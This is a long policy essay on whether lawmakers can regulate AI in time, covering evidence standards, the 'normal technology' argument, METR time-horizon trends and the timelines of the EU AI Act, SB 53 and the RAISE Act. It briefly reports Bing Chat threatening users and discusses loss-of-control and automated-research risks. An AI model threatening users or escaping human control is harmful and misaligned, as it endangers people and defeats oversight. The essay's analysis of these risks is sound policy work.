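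Amodei's concession carries some weight because he now wants binding regulation. He writes that in 2023 and 2024, Anthropic already thought AI might one day help people make biological weapons or might act on its own in ways that threatened humanity. It did not know exactly what form these risks would take, or how best to test for and reduce them, so it feared an early law would miss them. For this reason, Amodei had mixed feelings about SB 1047, a 2024 California bill on catastrophic risks from AI. His view also suited his company, which grew quickly while no such law bound it, and Frazier advises policymakers to remember how much money Amodei has at stake.

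The concession supports only the weaker claim. Anthropic had identified biological weapons and loss of control as risks years earlier, and both are among the four risks in its 2026 proposal. It didn't know enough to write precise safety requirements, but a law requiring companies to test for those dangers and publish the results would have needed far less detail. Amodei's main example of why he changed his mind is the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview, and testers can discover that kind of ability before a model reaches the public. He did not change his mind because of a long record of harm from deployed systems.

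### When deployment teaches

Legislators can learn from deployment when people can see the harm, trace it to its cause and recover from it before society depends on the technology.

In February 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, a chatbot that sometimes threatened its users, who quickly made the threats public. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) recounts that Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause, so the public couldn't trace the harm to the decisions behind it. Other harms are harder to notice. A language model trained not to insult a group of people openly may still associate that group with worse things in ways that no single user would spot.

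Companies have reasons to keep causes hidden. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice that warns employees against putting safety concerns in writing, because an opposing lawyer could use the documents in court. This also weakens Dickinson and Frazier's case for relying on lawsuits, since a court cannot order a company to hand over warnings that were never written down. Causes are also harder to trace when many businesses build products on the same model, because, as Kolt and colleagues point out, one flaw can then cause related failures in many places. A hospital and a bank might each report a small, odd fault, and nobody would connect the two unless both reports reached the same office.

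A company's commercial interest also affects what it chooses to learn from use. When OpenAI gave deception and persuasion a lower priority in its safety framework in 2025, an unnamed safety researcher told Fortune (2025) that this seemed reasonable, partly because persuasion is difficult to evaluate before deployment. Oren Etzioni, former head of the Allen Institute for AI, wondered whether the company was chasing revenue. Both could be right, since a real limit on testing can also be a convenient reason to release a product sooner. Outsiders can't tell how much each consideration counted.

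The case for learning by deployment is most vulnerable where it assumes that society can recover from the harm. A government can learn from a wave of medical spam and then act against it, but it can't learn from an engineered pandemic in the same way. Kolt and colleagues note that the case for intervening can get weaker as evidence accumulates. Closing a border works best at the start of an outbreak, because the disease may already be everywhere by the time officials know how it spreads.

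Watching a technology in use is a good way to study common harms, but a run of safe releases is also very poor evidence about rare disasters. Casper and colleagues give the example of the space shuttle *Challenger*, whose nine successful launches contributed to engineers' neglect of safety warnings before it exploded on the tenth. If each release of an AI system carried an independent 1% chance of catastrophe, twenty releases in a row would still be safe about 82% of the time (0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82).

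People may discover even visible and recoverable harm too late, because the widespread use that produces the evidence also makes them dependent on the technology. Eguiluz and colleagues worry about continuous deployment of AI in critical infrastructure, where people may recognise a problem only after it has done significant damage. Releasing a system to a few thousand users first would reveal many kinds of misuse while withdrawal was still easy. It would reveal little about effects on employment or elections, which depend on mass adoption, and some of the harms that appear only at that scale will be the hardest to undo.

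### Collingridge's remedy

Collingridge's own answer was to make decisions that are easy to correct, which he called "corrigible". People can discover a mistake in such a decision quickly and cheaply, and fix it at little expense. He considered prediction hopeless in the early days of a technology, so he wanted society to be able to recover from its mistakes.

In practice, this means that society should keep several alternatives available, prefer options with low fixed costs, and favour many small units over a few very large ones, according to Genus and Stirling. By contrast, Collingridge found that nuclear power, the space shuttle and big irrigation schemes took years to build, cost a great deal and relied on specialised infrastructure. Huge data centres share these features. The models that run in them are often much easier to correct, because a company can alter or withdraw a model that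 it runs on its own computers. But if the company publishes the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, anyone can copy them and the company can't get them back.

Croy objects that being able to correct mistakes costs money, and that a society can't decide how much to spend on it without some idea of how serious the mistakes will be. In 1908 nobody could have estimated the value of monitoring air pollution from cars. Croy argues that without any prediction, Collingridge has no grounds for preferring the correctable option. Croy proposes, more modestly, that people should always include some correctable options among those they develop. The objection is strongest against expensive precautions, but a government needs only a rough forecast to decide that AI companies should report serious accidents or be able to restore an earlier version of a model.

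Iterative deployment resembles Collingridge's remedy, since both rely on trial and error. But Collingridge wanted the groups with a stake in a technology to share power over it, each with a veto. Under voluntary iterative deployment, the developer decides when to release a system, what counts as an error and whether to correct it. Altman says that key decisions about AI should go through democratic processes, but iterative deployment does not require this.

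### How much evidence a law should need

In September 2024, while California was deciding whether to adopt SB 1047, seventeen researchers published a short statement, *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora et al., 2024). They argued that evidence of risk should meet a high standard before policymakers pursue "highly committal" policies, because a major law might otherwise do more harm than good. They wanted research on marginal risk, meaning how much danger AI adds to what people can already do with existing tools such as search engines. They also proposed a blueprint that would match possible future evidence to policy responses, so that people who disagreed about what AI would do could still agree on how to react.

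Casper and colleagues answer that a high standard of evidence favours whoever profits from delay. They quote three statements without attribution and ask readers to guess which are about AI. One comes from a doctor's 1965 testimony to Congress on tobacco, another from a 1990 paper opposing action on climate change, and the third from a 2024 letter by members of Congress against SB 1047. The similarity is embarrassing but doesn't prove that the letter was wrong. By 1965 researchers could study people who had smoked for decades, while SB 1047 concerned disasters that had not happened. But this difference also counts against a high standard of evidence, because nobody can observe an unprecedented disaster before it happens.

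Casper and colleagues also report that five of the seventeen researchers had ties to for-profit companies, which the statement did not disclose. One was Meta's vice president of AI research, and others had founded technology companies. A legislator deciding how far to trust the researchers' argument would have wanted to know about these ties, though the omission doesn't refute it.

Casper and colleagues want legislators to take evidence into account. They distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do, from process rules, which govern how they do it. In food law, banning an ingredient is a substantive rule, while requiring nutrition labels is a process rule. Scientific uncertainty can justify delaying a ban, but it is a reason to require the label now. They list fifteen measures for producing evidence about AI, including registration of frontier models, independent risk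 assessments, monitoring after deployment, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. By their count, as of February 2025 the EU had fully adopted nine of the fifteen and the United States only one, a government AI institute. California, New York and Illinois have since passed transparency laws.

The two camps agree on more than their language suggests. Bommasani and colleagues also favoured more transparency, reports of misuse after release and possibly a registry of capable models. Casper and colleagues accept that ignorance can be a legitimate reason to postpone a ban. They disagree mainly about whether the law should force companies to produce evidence now. Casper and colleagues have the better argument on this point, because it makes little sense to demand strong evidence before regulating while letting the companies that hold much of it withhold it.

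Process rules also have drawbacks. Dickinson and Frazier point out that if an agency can't evaluate the reports it receives, the public gets only the appearance of oversight. They cite American environmental impact statements, which may cost $250,000 to $2 million each, although the government has little information about whether they are worth it. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) describes another risk, "information capture", in which regulated companies gain control over decisions through the volume and complexity of what they submit.

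Better reporting also doesn't settle what to do when the first conclusive evidence of a danger would be a catastrophe. If the possible harms are reversible, it is reasonable to let companies deploy a system and leave regulators to show that something is wrong. But the developer should have to show before release that the risk is acceptably low if a mistake could be permanent. Amodei's proposal for outside testing moves toward this requirement for the most powerful models.

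## The case that speed is not the main obstacle

Regulating before a disaster is most urgent if AI changes the world as quickly as companies improve it. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that AI changes the world more slowly than that. They compare it to electricity, which took decades to transform the economy. If they are right, legislatures have much longer to act than the dates of model releases suggest. A separate objection is that law copes well enough with most new technology, and that when it fails, the cause is usually disagreement, inattention or a decision to wait.

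### From invention to diffusion

Narayanan and Kapoor divide technological change into four stages. Invention produces new AI methods and more capable models, and innovation turns them into products. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product. Diffusion is the wider process in which use spreads and organisations, laws and habits adapt. A review on Jotwell, a site where legal scholars discuss new work, gives an example: a new language model is an invention, a better legal research tool built on it is an innovation, and diffusion happens when many law firms start using the tool.

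When electricity arrived, factory owners replaced their steam engines with electric power and gained little. The large gains came only after they rebuilt their factories around production lines and changed how they hired, trained and managed workers. This took nearly 40 years from when Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station. In a 2026 conference keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan says that AI has barely begun this kind of reorganisation, even in software engineering, where people adopted it early.

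Progress is also slow where mistakes can cause serious harm. The program AlphaZero learned to play chess better than any human within hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop of practice and correction, but this took more than two decades because developers could not safely put thousands of unproven cars on the road at once. Narayanan and Kapoor also describe a tool from the company Epic that was meant to warn hospitals of sepsis. It looked accurate in testing but missed two-thirds of cases in practice. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which doesn't help a doctor who hasn't noticed the disease. Narayanan and Kapoor use the case to explain why organisations are slow to trust complex models with important decisions. But caution did not stop this tool from spreading, since hospitals were already using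 it before its faults were found.

Their figures on use are from August 2024, when 40% of American adults had tried generative AI but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Software companies have since adopted AI much faster. In a September 2026 post, Narayanan wrote that AI was writing nearly all the code at many of them, yet they still needed engineers and it was unclear how much their customers had gained. He estimates that coding was only about a third of the work before AI. The rest is deciding what to build, testing it, maintaining it and taking responsibility for it. If coding took a third of a team's time and AI eliminated that time, the team would get through only 1.5 times as much work.

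Narayanan and Kapoor say their argument applies "even if progress in AI methods can be arbitrarily sped up", because they think most benefits and risks come from deployment. If they are right, X in the condition for deliberation to work (the time until a change becomes irreversible) would be long for most of AI's effects, however quickly the models improve.

Some of that time exists only because of earlier laws. Narayanan and Kapoor list the Food and Drug Administration's supervision of medical devices as one of the speed limits. If Congress repealed such rules, or agencies stopped enforcing them, risky uses of AI could spread faster.

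### What they now grant about automated research

In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor rejected the idea of a fast takeoff. They thought AI would gradually take over more of AI research, with no single moment when recursive self-improvement began. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan put more weight on rapid technical change in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), which announces a new research organisation, STABL. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and want to measure how close AI is to automating AI research, so that society has early warning.

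They still think human and organisational change will set the pace, but they want to remove some obstacles. For instance, if clinical trials delay new medicines, they ask whether computer simulation could make testing faster and how regulators might have to change. Such reforms would spread AI's benefits sooner, but they would also shorten the delay that, according to the 2025 argument, gives legislators time.

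Their doubts about automated research rest on what they call a "growing chasm" between tasks with easily checked answers, at which AI has improved rapidly, and open-ended ones. When they had AI agents carry out research projects and write papers, expert reviewers rejected the results. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a similar test by the research group Epoch AI. Agents had to invent a training technique as good as one in a recent paper they had not seen. With thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, the best attempt achieved 15% of the human researchers' improvement. This early result covers only one technique, and a company could still make rapid progress through many smaller improvements that are easy to check.

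Narayanan says in his keynote that the whole framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement. He doesn't expect one soon, and he thinks that even a laboratory that achieved it would face outside limits, such as clinical trials that last 10 to 15 years. In his September post he predicts that people will still have essential work between the tasks they hand to AI, even when AI can do every task that anyone can specify. But he warns that a research loop with no people in it could end human control, and he calls such a loop a better target for regulation than compute thresholds.

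Legislators who took that warning seriously would have to watch the companies' own research as well as how hospitals, banks and employers use AI.

### Where slow diffusion offers no protection

In *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026), Kapoor and Narayanan accept that criminals can use AI without first retraining a workforce or redesigning a factory. Their case against emergency restrictions on AI companies therefore depends on whether new tools help defenders more than attackers. They point out that programs anyone could download have outperformed people at finding software flaws for years. Defenders used these programs to repair their own systems, and security improved. Even so, for a time, 15-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites and search engines.

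Kapoor and Narayanan also accept that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies are poorly defended, and their own account of diffusion implies that such organisations will be slow to adopt new defences. Slow diffusion makes this danger worse, because an attacker may start using a model in the week it appears, while a hospital is still working out how to pay for protection. They propose public investment in "resilience", the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. They say this requires governments to pass laws, find money and coordinate many agencies, so the speed of legislatures still matters.

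AI companies can put AI to use just as fast. *Lab vs. Life*, an essay comparing rival forecasts, notes that in AI 2027 a company develops superintelligence in relative isolation, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor expect progress to depend on feedback from real-world use. Some evidence now favours the faster picture. Salvaggio reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's benchmark scores improved as much in the past year as they previously would have in two. METR attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI help with code, "with substantial uncertainty". Benchmarks mostly contain tasks with checkable answers, so the estimate is compatible with a large gap between AI's performance on those tasks and on open-ended research, but it is harder to reconcile with the idea that automating tasks leaves the pace of research largely unchanged.

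*The coming acceleration*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, predicts that self-improving AI could cut diffusion from decades to years. Narayanan's point about clinical trials is a good answer to the promise that AI will cure most diseases within a few years, but a weaker answer to fears about hacking or mass surveillance, which need no clinical trial. The 2025 essay also leaves out military AI, because much of it is classified and its dynamics are different. The diffusion argument was therefore not meant to cover the Pentagon's order to deploy new models within 30 days.

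### What it would mean for law to keep up

People who complain that law cannot keep up with technology rarely define "keeping up". Lyria Bennett Moses, a legal scholar at the University of New South Wales, made this objection in *Adapting the Law to Technological Change*. All conduct is already subject to law, she wrote, and killing someone with a newly invented device is still murder. Bennett Moses (2007), in *Recurring Dilemmas*, adds that the image of a race treats law and technology as two objects whose progress someone could measure and compare. Most inventions, such as the electric can opener, need no legal response. In her account, the technologies that cause direct legal trouble are those that let people do something new, and the trouble takes four forms:

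- **A need for special laws.** Railways endangered workers and nearby towns in ways that called for new rules. A requirement to test frontier models before release would be a law of this kind.
- **Uncertainty about existing rules.** Lawyers once asked whether data stored in a computer counted as "writing" under the law of wills. They now ask who is liable when an AI system causes harm.
- **Rules that cover too much or too little.** Compute thresholds can do both.
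- **Rules whose justification has disappeared.** Some court procedures may depend on lawsuits being expensive to prepare, and Narayanan's keynote mentions that AI has made them much easier to file.

Courts can resolve many uncertainties, and agencies and law reform bodies can find and repair many badly fitting rules. Bennett Moses therefore wants reformers to consider all of these institutions. She doubts that legislators can solve the problem with "technology-neutral" statutes, since nobody can draft for every future technology. Her argument implies that legislatures don't need to settle a large share of AI questions themselves.

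*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) goes much further. Like Dickinson and Frazier, it favours the common law, which judges develop case by case, over special laws for each new technology.

Friedman (2001) points out in *Does Technology Require New Law?* that technology changes how easy a law is to break and to enforce, which this approach can miss. Fraud is illegal whether or not the fraudster uses AI, but the law may fail to control it if AI lets one person send a million convincing, individually written messages and the police can investigate only a handful of the crimes.

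Bennett Moses acknowledges that the race metaphor contains "an important insight", because new technology does create legal problems. The measures that matter most in a fast takeoff, such as outside testing or limits on fully automated AI research, belong to her category of special laws, and a court is unlikely to invent them while deciding a lawsuit.

### Delay as a political choice

In their May 2026 essay, Kapoor and Narayanan also argue that the United States has done so little because decades of growing procedural demands and accumulating "veto points", places where somebody can block a proposal, have hobbled the government. Their best evidence is that the federal government had by then taken no concrete action on transparency, audits or legal protection for safety researchers, even though people who fear superintelligence and people who consider AI a normal technology both support these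 measures. They should have been easy to adopt if the only difficulty were that AI changes too fast to understand.

State legislatures faced the same pace of AI development as Congress, yet they introduced 700 AI bills in 2024 alone, by Narayanan and Kapoor's count, and passed dozens. Some of those laws may be bad, but the pace of AI cannot by itself explain why Congress passed so little.

"Political delay" covers several different things. One is deadlock. *The Fight to Rein In AI Is Dividing Washington* (Nix, 2026) reported in September 2026 that lawmakers were under growing pressure to act but could agree on little about what to do. Another is inattention. *The left is missing out on AI* (Kagan-Kans, 2026) argues that the left as a movement has largely refused to take AI seriously and has ceded the debate to the right. Opponents may also object on principle. Companies protecting their own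 interests fought California's SB 1047, but so did scholars who thought the state was exceeding its legitimate authority. A government that rejects a bill for that reason has made a decision, so the lack of a law should not be counted as delay.

Legislators can also choose to wait. Technology Liberation Front's *Three short responses to the pacing problem* (2018) compares regulation to a "real option", an economist's term for an investment that a firm can make now or put off. The option to regulate later is worth keeping only while the legislature can still use it, and a fast takeoff might shorten that time.

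Speed and politics are also hard to separate. Thierer (2022), in *Governing Emerging Technology*, blames a combination of fast and complex innovation, nearly permanent regulation and a fragmented society. Rapid change gives a divided legislature more unsettled facts to argue about. More time might not end the argument, because evidence, according to Narayanan and Kapoor, is unlikely to resolve the deepest differences between the two camps.

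Whether politics or speed is the main obstacle depends on how soon irreversible harm would occur. Suppose a cooperative legislature would need 14 months to pass and enforce a law, and deadlock would add two years, for a total of 38 months. If the harm is four years away, the law arrives in time despite the deadlock. If it is two years away, the deadlock makes the law too late. If it is six months away, even a cooperative legislature would be too late. People who call politics the main obstacle are claiming that most important AI problems resemble the two-year case. A fast takeoff would make more of them resemble the six-month case.

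Deadlock also harms democracy in another way. Kapoor and Narayanan observe that when Congress cannot act, unilateral action by the president starts to look like the only way to get anything done. They warn that governments that don't invest in resilience now may be forced into more drastic measures later. On their account, political delay could itself cause an emergency in which decisions are made without deliberation.

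### What each view predicts

In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan suggests a different measure for each stage of change: benchmarks for models, studies of how much products help their users, surveys of adoption, and economic statistics for wider change. The 2025 essay singles out the adoption rate of new applications, because very rapid adoption of a dangerous use would leave regulators no time to intervene.

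Narayanan and Kapoor also predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams, at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. If AI clearly outperforms trained people at forecasting, Narayanan and Kapoor were wrong about how close people already are to the limit of forecasting accuracy. If it outperforms them at persuasion, that would weaken the case more, because voters and legislators could then lose control of the debate well before the economy had changed much.

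| Claim | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion leaves time to regulate | Benchmark scores soar while working practices and productivity change slowly | High-risk uses spread widely within a year or two, or attackers adopt AI much faster than defenders |
| Automated research will not cause a sudden break | Companies automate nearly all research tasks and progress quickens only moderately | Progress accelerates sharply, or AI builds its successors without people |
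| Most AI problems need no new statute | Courts and agencies handle new cases under existing rules | Serious harms fall outside those rules, or become too cheap and numerous to police |
| Politics causes most of the delay | Legislatures facing the same models act at very different speeds, and widely supported bills stall | Legislatures that agree and have good advice still act too late |

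## How fast AI and legislatures have moved

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and it entered into force 39 months later. By late 2026, the length of tasks that the strongest AI models could complete was doubling in less than four months.

### The length of tasks that AI can complete

The second figure comes from METR, which expresses a model's ability as a "time horizon", measured in human working time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the method. METR collects tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, whose results a computer can check. It pays skilled professionals to complete them and records how long they take. Each AI agent then attempts every task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results. In simplified form, the curve is:

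P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

Here P is the probability that the agent succeeds, t is the time a human expert needs for the task, and b measures how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon h is the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. If b were 1, an agent with a two-hour horizon would succeed at 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take METR's human testers. Agents usually finish several times faster. The testers start each task without knowing the project, like a new hire, and someone who already knew it would often need less time. A two-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that the agent can replace two hours of an experienced employee's work.

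In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* put the average doubling time at 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. The 131-day estimate has a confidence interval of 107 to 161 days. METR had just enlarged its set of tasks, and the older set gave 165 days for the period since 2023, so the apparent speed of progress depends noticeably on which tasks METR includes.

Models then began to exceed what the test could reliably measure. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was already about 12 hours, as she recounts in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). But the confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to distinguish between strong models. In May METR warned that its measurements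 above 16 hours were unreliable.

In November, METR published an update with longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) reports that the best models could now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this time horizon was doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Most of the human completion times in the new task set are estimates, because timing experts on week-long tasks is slow and expensive.

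The doubling time is more reliable than the horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed METR's earlier data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, while a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times longer or shorter. If every task takes people twice as long as METR thinks, every model's horizon doubles, but the rate of growth stays the same. An error that affects only the long tasks would change the rate, and ErnestScribbler could not rule out such an error.

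### Whether progress sped up in 2026

The kind of acceleration that matters for a fast takeoff would shorten the doubling time. The November figure of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, lies between METR's January estimates for the periods since 2023 and since 2024. By this measure, AI was improving faster than its long-run average, but it's not clear that progress sped up during 2026.

Other measures give more support for an acceleration. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026), Epoch AI compared several curves on four measures of capability. Three of the four had sped up, and the best explanation was the arrival of reasoning models in 2024, which work through a problem at length before answering. These models improved two to three times as fast as other models. The fourth measure, a set of unusual machine-learning problems that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, showed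 no acceleration. The three that sped up mostly involve programming or mathematics, where a computer can mark the answers and companies can train models on the marks.

The strongest evidence for 2026 is METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed. METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined data on unreleased models for the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The central estimate is 1.9 times the pace before October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), based on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4.

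Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain the change, and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. Readers have to take some of this on trust because of Anthropic's redactions.

The result depends a good deal on the unreleased models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concedes that someone who looked only at public models could argue that there was one jump, at Claude Mythos Preview, and otherwise no change of pace. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement.) Adding the internal models makes that reading much harder to defend, which fits Davidson's worry that people who see only public products will misjudge the pace.

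AI's progress has been less impressive on work that is hard to grade. For its November update, METR asked models to design evaluations that it could use in its own research. Faisal reports that staff found none of the designs good enough to use, although Claude Opus 5.5 came close and every model a year earlier had fallen clearly short.

In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI measured how often agents finish its researchers' assignments without human help. On assignments that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). On assignments that would take four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded at 79% of assignments to monitor a training run but only 25% of those to write the code that runs finished models.

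In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) uses such figures to argue that forecasters greatly overestimate what AI can do in practice. If an agent must succeed 80% of the time, the horizons projected from METR's tests are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure of about 16 minutes and 41 times as long as Google's of about 9 minutes. Naam's comparison depends on converting one index into another, and some real assignments may be impossible for anyone, which would make the agents look worse. These problems are unlikely to explain a gap this large. Still, success rates in the OpenAI data at least doubled in seven months, which is fast by parliamentary standards.

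### Five years of the EU AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021. The Council adopted its position on 6 December 2022, less than a week after OpenAI released ChatGPT. It had drafted some provisions on general-purpose AI before that release. Parliament adopted its position in June 2023, with more detailed duties for the developers of such models. Negotiators settled the dispute over those duties in a long session that ended on 9 December 2023. Parliament approved the final text in March 2024 and the Council in May, and the Act entered into force on 1 August.

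EU lawmakers reached a political agreement on rules for general-purpose models about a year after ChatGPT's release, helped by already having an AI bill before them. Applying the rules took much longer. Developers' duties began in August 2025, and the Commission's power to fine them for violations began only in August 2026, 44 months after the release.

The rules for "high-risk" uses, such as AI that screens job applicants, have moved even more slowly, although they were the core of the 2021 proposal. They were due to apply in August 2026, but the technical standards companies needed to comply were late. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules to as late as December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. December 2027 would be 80 months after the 2021 proposal, and legislators spent fewer than half of those months debating and adopting the Act.

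The postponement was part of the Digital Omnibus package. *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) describes the package as a deregulatory response to geopolitical competition. On that account, politics caused part of the delay. Even the original timetable was slow compared with AI progress, but the speed of that progress doesn't explain why the standards were late.

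### What European experts expected

Ojanen and colleagues ran a Policy Delphi, a survey in several rounds that maps where experts disagree. In an ordinary Delphi study, participants see one another's answers and can revise their own until the group approaches a consensus. A Policy Delphi doesn't require consensus, and the researchers didn't ask participants to revise their answers.

The researchers tested their questions at a meeting in Brussels in October 2023, then invited 203 specialists from universities, think tanks, industry and EU institutions in April 2024. Twenty-two answered the first round and nineteen the second, 29 different people in all. They rated statements on five-point scales, either for likelihood and desirability or for importance, and explained their answers in writing.

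In the first round, 81% thought it likely or very likely that AI would develop too fast for governments to keep up over the next ten years, leaving gaps in regulation. Nobody thought it unlikely. Only about a third expected the AI Act's risk-based approach to be future-proof as general-purpose systems improved, and most of the rest were neutral.

When participants were asked what would keep the Act up to date, the largest share, 84%, said sufficient resources for the EU's AI Office and national authorities were important. For updating the rules through secondary legislation, the figure was 78%. To keep its laws current, the EU relies heavily on definitions that avoid naming particular technologies, and 61% called these important. Regulatory sandboxes scored lowest of the six options. These experts seem to have worried less about the Act's wording than about whether authorities would have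 the money and staff to apply it.

Participants also wanted more citizen involvement in AI policy but doubted that it would happen. When they had to rank their priorities, they put citizen involvement last. One expert explained that democratic decisions are slow because governments must consult every group in society. Another disagreed that law should try to keep up with technology, arguing that regulation "sets out societal values and expectations" to which new technologies should conform.

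The survey is evidence of what some well-informed Europeans believed in mid-2024, but it is weak evidence about how fast governments can act. Only about one in seven invitees took part, and hardly any participants came from industry. The main question also combined two claims, that governments will fall behind and that gaps will result, without defining what it means to keep up. A participant who expected a few minor gaps could therefore have given the same answer as one who expected a loss of control.

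### American states and Congress

California has acted faster than the EU, though on narrower questions. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The legislature passed it in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September. Wiener introduced a successor, SB 53, in January 2025. Newsom signed it in September, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, about 12 months after its introduction. That figure understates how long the process took, because legislators had already held much of the debate over SB 1047. Counting from the introduction of SB 1047, the process took 23 months.

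New York's RAISE Act, which also requires large developers to disclose safety information, was introduced in March 2025. Both chambers had passed it by June, but Governor Kathy Hochul did not sign it until December, after negotiating changes. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, 22 months after its introduction. The legislature took three of those months, and the governor's review and the time companies were given to prepare took almost all of the rest.

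Congress has produced less over a longer period. Sam Altman told a Senate hearing in May 2023 that the government should license the most powerful models. That autumn Senator Chuck Schumer organised nine private forums with executives, researchers and advocates, and in May 2024 he and three colleagues published a roadmap of priorities. The Take It Down Act, which bans publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI, became law in 2025, 11 months after its introduction. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 against a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. At the beginning of December 2026, 43 months after Altman's hearing, Congress had still not passed a binding statute on frontier models, and the MONITOR Act and competing bills were only proposals.

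Congress settled the question of intimate images made with AI in under a year, but after more than three years it has not settled on rules for frontier models. The images have obvious victims and almost no defenders, while rules for frontier models divide both parties and affect some of the richest companies in the country. This supports the view that politics explains much of the delay, although frontier models were also the subject on which the facts kept changing.

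### What AI does while a bill is pending

If a measure of capability doubles every d months and a law takes m months, the measure grows by a factor of 2^(m/d) in that time. The table applies this formula to METR's time horizon, using the latest doubling time of 3.6 months and the January estimates of 4.3 months for the trend since 2023 and 6.4 months for the trend since 2019.

| A law that takes as long as | Months | Doubling every 3.6 months | Every 4.3 months | Every 6.4 months |
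|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | 12 | 10 times | 7 times | 4 times |
| The RAISE Act | 22 | 70 times | 35 times | 11 times |
| The EU AI Act, to entry into force | 39 | 1,800 times | 540 times | 70 times |

The doubling time makes little difference over one year but a very large one over three. The figure of 1,800 assumes that a trend measured over a short period will continue for another 39 months, and nobody can know whether it will. With a 3.6-month doubling time, shortening a law's timetable from 39 months to 22 reduces the multiple from 1,800 to 70.

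Something close to this has already happened. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, while the AI Act was being negotiated, and METR estimates its time horizon at 3.5 minutes. GPT-5, with a horizon of 214 minutes, came out in August 2025, the month the Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply. The horizon grew about 61-fold in 29 months.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks lasting between 2 and 30 minutes are nearly equally hard for AI. Raising a time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A good part of the 61-fold rise from GPT-4 to GPT-5 fell within this easier range, so the rise does not mean that GPT-5 was 61 times as capable in any ordinary sense.

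The benchmark is an even less direct measure of AI's effect on society. If an insurance office's claims each take a clerk 30 minutes and AI already handles them reliably, raising its horizon from 8 hours to 80 changes nothing for the office. But a skilled hacker may need 40 hours to break into a hospital's network, and the same increase could turn a tool that was useless for this into a dangerous one. The size of the increase alone doesn't indicate which kind of use a law will have to address.

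The calculation is more useful to legislators as a warning against relying on old evidence. A committee that studied GPT-4 would have seen an AI that struggled with ten-minute programming tasks. Two years later, the committee's findings about what AI could do on its own would have been badly out of date, though its findings about privacy or bias might have held up well.

### Laws passed in days or weeks

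Legislatures can move much faster than any of these timetables. Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act, which expanded surveillance and police powers, 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. AI's time horizon would grow by only about a third in 45 days, even if it doubled every 3.6 months.

The PATRIOT Act received little deliberation. The House Judiciary Committee had unanimously approved a compromise bill, but House leaders replaced it overnight with a different text, which members voted on the same day. The final version went from introduction to signature in three days, and only one senator voted against it. The 9/11 Commission later judged that the provisions for sharing information between intelligence officers and criminal investigators were, on balance, beneficial. The government relied on another provision to collect the phone records of millions of Americans. A federal privacy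 board reported in 2014 that it knew of no counterterrorism investigation in which this programme had made a concrete difference. An appeals court held in 2015 that the Act had never authorised the programme, and Congress ended it that June, nearly fourteen years after passing the law.

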